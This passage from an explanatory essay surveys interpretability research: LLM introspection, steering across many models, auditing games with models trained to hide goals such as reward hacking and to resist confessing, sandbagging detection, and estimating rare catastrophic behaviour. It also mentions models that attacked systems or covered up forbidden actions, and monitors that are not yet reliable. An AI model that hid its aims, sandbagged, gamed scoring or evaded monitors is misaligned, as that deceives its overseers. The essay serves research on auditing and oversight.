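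### Scale, post-training or scoring?

Within a family of models, larger ones seem to be better at introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested six Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 models on tasks that a bias towards "yes" can't affect. Those with 1 billion parameters did no better than chance. The ability appeared reliably at 2 to 3 billion and generally grew with size. Size explains little of the difference between families, though, since Gemma 3 27B can name concepts while much larger models struggle to.

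The evidence that post-training matters is stronger. Lindsey found that base versions of Claude reported injections about as often without one as with one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same in the base version of Gemma 3 27B, then used the published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B to find which stage of training produces the ability to distinguish the two cases. Supervised fine-tuning didn't help. The ability appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

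The researchers then ran that stage themselves with 5,000 pairs. Afterwards, the model reported an injection 14.4 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. After training on the preferred responses alone, the difference was −13.5 points, so false alarms were more common than correct reports. Leaving out any one type of training data had little effect. A standard method with ordinary data can therefore produce the ability, which is evidence against the idea that it requires Anthropic's particular training. This result doesn't explain why Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than other Claude models.

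Post-training can also hide the ability. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations made the model report far more injections, with some false alarms. Lindsey had similarly found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
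| Llama 3.1 405B, layer 84 | not given separately | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, layer 30 | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The scoring rule matters too, because a model can carry information about an injection even when its sampled answer is "no". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling answers. They injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier exchange and removed it before asking, so it could affect the answer only through the stored keys and values.

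With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Detecting that difference from samples would take about 40,000 answers per condition, by the rule of thumb used earlier for code comments. When the prompt included a text explaining how introspection could work, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The logit lens showed a strong signal around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but it faded in the last two or three layers.

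The same text had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen did best, at 84%, with a vague question preceded by meaningless filler. Nobody has a good explanation for this. All three models tested showed the late fading, so some findings about internals do carry over between models. But a prompt that brings out an ability in one model may suppress it in another.

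### Steering methods on 36 models

The effects of steering vary just as much across models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three published steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tried these methods on only a few models.

Two of the methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. Researchers make a function vector for naming capitals by giving a model prompts that pair countries with their capitals, averaging the output of each of the attention heads that matter most, and summing the averages. They then add this sum to the residual stream when the prompt contains a country but no examples. The task vector method is simpler, since researchers just copy the whole residual-stream vector from a prompt with examples into one without.

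Da Silva and colleagues counted how often function vectors and task vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples. Function vectors did so for 20% of model-task combinations with the usual settings, and for 52% after a long search for better settings. Task vectors did so for 35%. Each function-vector test had only 50 questions, so chance could put some cases near the threshold on either side, but it can't explain such a high failure rate.

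The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. On a test of truthfulness, it raised the score for correct answers from 0.41 to 0.52 in the original Llama 7B, one of the models for which its inventors had reported success. It made no difference to the score of Llama 3 8B, and it lowered that of Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46. In several models, correct and incorrect answers became probable at the same layer, so comparing layers couldn't tell them apart.

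The researchers found no pattern in the number of layers, the number of heads, the vocabulary size or other design features that explained the failures. A result from one or two open models is therefore weak evidence about Claude, and the same is true in reverse. Researchers who studied only one company's models could easily have missed the problem.

### What outsiders can examine in late 2026

Outsiders can study large models as well as small ones, since they can download Kimi K3. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its Claude models, so nobody outside the company can say which open model is closest in size.

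Hardware is a tighter limit. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes. The researcher who got the null result had rented eight 80-gigabyte processors, 640 gigabytes in total, so he or she had to round the weights to 8 bits, which might have affected the outcome. Even at 4 bits, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need about 1.4 terabytes. Most published experiments on open models therefore use much smaller ones.

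Laboratories have also released some of their tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey published the code for their improved Jacobian lens, downloadable ready-made lenses, and an online demonstration on Qwen 3.6 27B that people can use without their own hardware. Open models also have advantages. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had contributors from Anthropic, yet it used Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, and OLMo's checkpoints let anyone check which stage of training produced the introspective ability.

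### Anthropic changes its priorities

Even researchers with full access to the largest models have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, it announced that it now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

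Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in its chain of thought, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both reasons support libraryofbabel, because finding out why a particular Claude model did something requires examining that model.

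A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text looks more promising. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do it. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone:

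activation → description → rebuilt activation.

Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a useful description could still contain false details. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods when they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

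Anthropic now monitors its production models with systems built on tools that translate activations, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models. Outsiders can therefore look for errors in the method, but they can't measure how often Anthropic's monitors miss something in Claude.

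## When do internals reveal more than samples?

Black-box methods use only a model's input and output text, while white-box methods also use its weights or activations. Researchers can compare methods by hiding something in a model and seeing which methods find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind, called an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its developers scored it and to conceal this aim. Four teams of people searched for the aim without knowing what it was, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

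That score doesn't show how much the internals contributed. One technique from the study, making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, doesn't require access to internals. In another 2025 game, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. The two games had different targets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of access. Researchers also can't repeat a game with the same people once those people know the answer.

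### An AI investigator with different tools

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half the versions on example conversations and half on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all 56 not to confess, using a more effective method for half of each group.

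The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. The researchers gave it one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times per model. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools were all black-box. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the model continued raw text without chat markers, to 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages, and to 51.6% when it had to begin its reply with given words. In each case, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent wrote its own prompts, these techniques did no better than chat.

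Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the model had been trained. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool steered the model towards honesty, but this often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed false leads.

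White-box tools helped the agent find one model's behaviour but not another's. The first model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It found it in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. The second model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When this model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

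These results measure what one agent could do with each tool, and the internals may contain much more than it found. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The tools also used different prompts. Three of the white-box tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the best black-box tools used prompts that the second model could tailor to the agent's hints. Activations may contain little about a subject that the prompt doesn't bring up, so some of the black-box lead may come from better prompts. Reading the activations while the model responds to the best black-box tools' prompts would be a fairer comparison.

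Neither kind of tool did well on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

A model's internals can contain information that its answers leave out. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to disclose the user's gender when asked directly. White-box methods found strong signals of female gender in its activations during the refusal. But a direct question is a very weak black-box test, and the AuditBench results suggest that less direct prompts can get around such refusals.

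### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Internals did much better when the investigator also had activations from before the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the original model and the fine-tuned one. At each of the first five token positions, they took the middle layer's activation vectors and calculated the average difference:

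δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).

The differences (δ) revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. The researchers translated δ into tokens with tools such as the logit lens, and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. When they steered a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

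They then gave these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and compared it with agents that could only prompt the models. All the agents could prompt both the original and the fine-tuned version of each model. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Found the broad aim | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
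| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences was more than twice as good at finding the broad aim and about 30 times as good at finding details, though it had only a tenth as many prompts. The factor of 30 is imprecise, because a few more successes for the other agent would reduce it a lot. But the overall advantage is large, and it remained when the agent with activation differences had no prompts.

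The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a network can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the original model's. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if fine-tuning had made them represent its subject even in unrelated text, and the result for the third was unclear.

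Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. Adding one ordinary text for every ten special ones reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify more than the broad topic. The added text also made it harder for one small Llama model to learn the false facts it was supposed to learn. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

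So the method works very well on models built for auditing experiments, but it may not reveal what a company's broad post-training has done. The same problem could affect AuditBench. Its conversation-trained models learned their behaviours from data that was half ordinary conversations, which may be one reason white-box tools helped less with them. It can't be the only reason, because the tools also failed on document-trained models with the stronger training against confession.

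### Behaviour too rare to sample

The case for studying internals is strongest when a behaviour is too rare to be likely to appear in a sample. If a million random prompts produce no dangerous answer, the true rate is probably below about 3 in a million, since a rate that high would have only a 5% chance of producing none. But a rate of 3 in a million would still produce about 3,000 dangerous answers over a billion conversations.

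The prompts in a test can also differ from those in real use. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it infers from the news articles in its input that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on today's articles, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit. Someone who could read the model's internals might find the check for the year without writing a convincing article from 2032.

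Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organization that wants to estimate the probability of such behaviour from the structure of the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose that a model does something catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and that each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

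10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who only watches for catastrophes would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one, but knowing the structure lets them measure each of the three conditions separately with about a million samples, or 3 million in total, and multiply the results.

Three million samples give only a rough answer, because each condition would turn up about once and might not turn up at all. With 100 million samples per condition, each would turn up about 100 times, so each estimate would have an error of about 10%, and their product an error of about 17%. Even this is a tiny fraction of the number of samples needed to observe the catastrophe itself.

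The reduction in samples depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If all three always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. Measuring each condition separately would give the same results in both cases, so the investigator has to learn how the conditions are related from the network itself or from far more samples.

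### The matching sampling principle

The center's research is based on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, whenever random sampling can estimate a network's average output, some method of reasoning from the network's structure can do so at least as well in the same amount of time. The method may need an explanation of that structure to work from. The conjecture also covers probabilities, since a probability is the average of an output that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't.

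The average of n random samples has an expected squared error of the variance divided by n. The center writes ε² for 1/n, so the structural method has to satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. For example, suppose that a rough argument says a yes-or-no network answers yes 50% of the time, but the true figure is 49%. The variance is about 0.25. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, just small enough to detect the difference. The principle implies that something in the network's structure accounts for the missing percentage point, or that the method can find it by checking cases in the time allowed.

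As it stands, this bound has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. The center's full version therefore gives the network a second input, c, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. The bound then applies to the average over all values of c:

average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance.

The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights, so it has no room for a table of answers to every possible c.

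A method can match sampling's accuracy and still fail to detect rare dangers. If a rare event has probability p, its variance is about p, so n samples give a squared error of about p/n. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever n is less than 1/p. With a million samples and an event that happens once in a billion runs, guessing zero easily matches sampling, even though it can't detect the event. The center expects that a method good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. This is a further hope that doesn't follow from the principle.

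### Inferring a pattern and deducing it

The method also has to be "mechanistic", which the center has not defined formally. Roughly, it has to deduce the answer from the network's structure rather than infer it from examples. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried so far. Someone who estimates from these samples that the average output is 1 assumes that whatever produced those outputs also applies to the other inputs, without finding out what it was.

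A mechanistic method may not make that assumption. Suppose its only explanation is a rough argument for an average of zero, and the network has 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. The method can count only the 100 cases it has checked, so its estimate is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. That is far too low if the network really does output 1 every time, but the center believes there would then be a short explanation for this, and a method that had the explanation could deduce the correct average of 1.

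Deduction can also work when searching for examples is hopeless. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but anyone who recognizes the function can treat its outputs as random and estimate the probability of each at 2⁻²⁵⁶.

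The principle remains unproven. The center had also made a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic method could always do slightly better than sampling. With n samples, a sampler's squared error is proportional to 1/n. Its total error over all sample sizes is therefore infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The center conjectured that some mechanistic method always keeps this total finite. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is true for several kinds of problem but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The result does not refute the original principle, which only requires a mechanistic method to match sampling.

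### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often rare events occur, using trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They gave each network random sequences of tokens, such as fragments of Python code, and asked how often a particular token would be the most likely next one. They chose tokens that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. To find the true rates, they ran each network about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. The methods being tested were limited to 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually find no examples.

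One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the event more common. To correct for the change, it counts each input x that produces the event as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p is the original distribution. Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁸ and q makes every input that produces the event a million times more likely. The event then occurs in 1% of samples, or about 655 times in 65,536. Each occurrence counts as one millionth, so the estimate is 1% of one millionth, which equals the true rate of 10⁻⁸.

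Another approach splits the last layer's activation vector for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. Hilton compares this to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle and also considering a blue triangle and a red circle. The method turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones without running the network again. But it assumes the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

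Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Hilton concluded that black-box methods were in the lead, but acknowledged that the label is somewhat arbitrary. The importance-sampling methods used gradients to find promising inputs, and calculating gradients requires the weights, so someone who could only send prompts to a model couldn't have used these methods as they were.

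Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested the same networks in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and got a different ranking of the methods. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and so gave an estimate of zero. Partly to deal with such zeros, Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which an investigator in a real case wouldn't know.

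Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, generates variations on them and repeats. If one in ten passes each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer networks and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better than the staged method because it tends to overestimate. It could therefore suit someone who would rather have a false alarm than miss a danger.

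All of these tests concern a single token after random input, in networks far smaller than any current chatbot. Wu and Hilton note that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long texts or actions in the outside world.

### Networks with random weights

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to untrained networks, because they contain no learned structure. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the main result, from May 2026. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, consists of feed-forward layers without attention. The task is to estimate the network's average output when the inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

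The center's method does this without running the network. It calculates how averages, variances and more complicated relationships between neurons change from layer to layer. The calculation is easy for a single neuron. These networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate of that average from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

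For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the method reaches a given accuracy with about 1/n of the arithmetic that sampling needs, ignoring constant factors. In networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30% with about as much arithmetic as N samples would take, although N samples would probably not include such an event at all. But the program often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimized it for the hardware.

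The method also breaks down as networks get deeper. In June 2026, the center invited outsiders to improve on it in a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, although the center strongly expected that the best possible methods would not involve sampling.

Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveyed the entrants' published methods with help from a language model. One of the best methods without sampling had less than a quarter of the error of a version of the center's own method, but about eight times the error of a sampler that spread its inputs very evenly over all directions. In a separate entry, the team behind this method calculated the first nine layers mathematically and used the result to correct a sampled estimate. This reduced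 the error by 17.6%, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

These figures may not represent the best entries. The original forum post, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites an entrant who found 864 entries that outscored their own, nearly all of them undocumented. Phase 2, which closed in October, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Wider and shallower networks should favour the center's approach, but the published evidence favours careful sampling for the deeper networks of Phase 1.

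### How far this is from a language model

A trained language model is much harder to explain than any of these networks. The center's method currently assumes that the weights are random, but training creates specific relationships between neurons that the method would have to follow. The center hopes to update an explanation after each training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the eventual goal of using such an explanation to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, then training the model to lower the estimate. This could work even if no sample ever contained a failure, but somebody would still have to define what counts as a catastrophe and choose which inputs to consider.

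Researchers have struggled to fully explain even tiny trained networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest one Hilton's research center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The center's researchers failed to explain one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort. By comparison, microgpt, which only invents first names, has 4,192 parameters, and Llama 3.1 has 405 billion.

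The center doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, because its only purpose is to let an algorithm calculate an estimate. This differs from most interpretability research, and from crystal_revenge's advice to learn from the insides of small models. If the approach ever works on a language model, a company could find out that the model will do something disastrous once in a trillion conversations, even though nobody can explain why.
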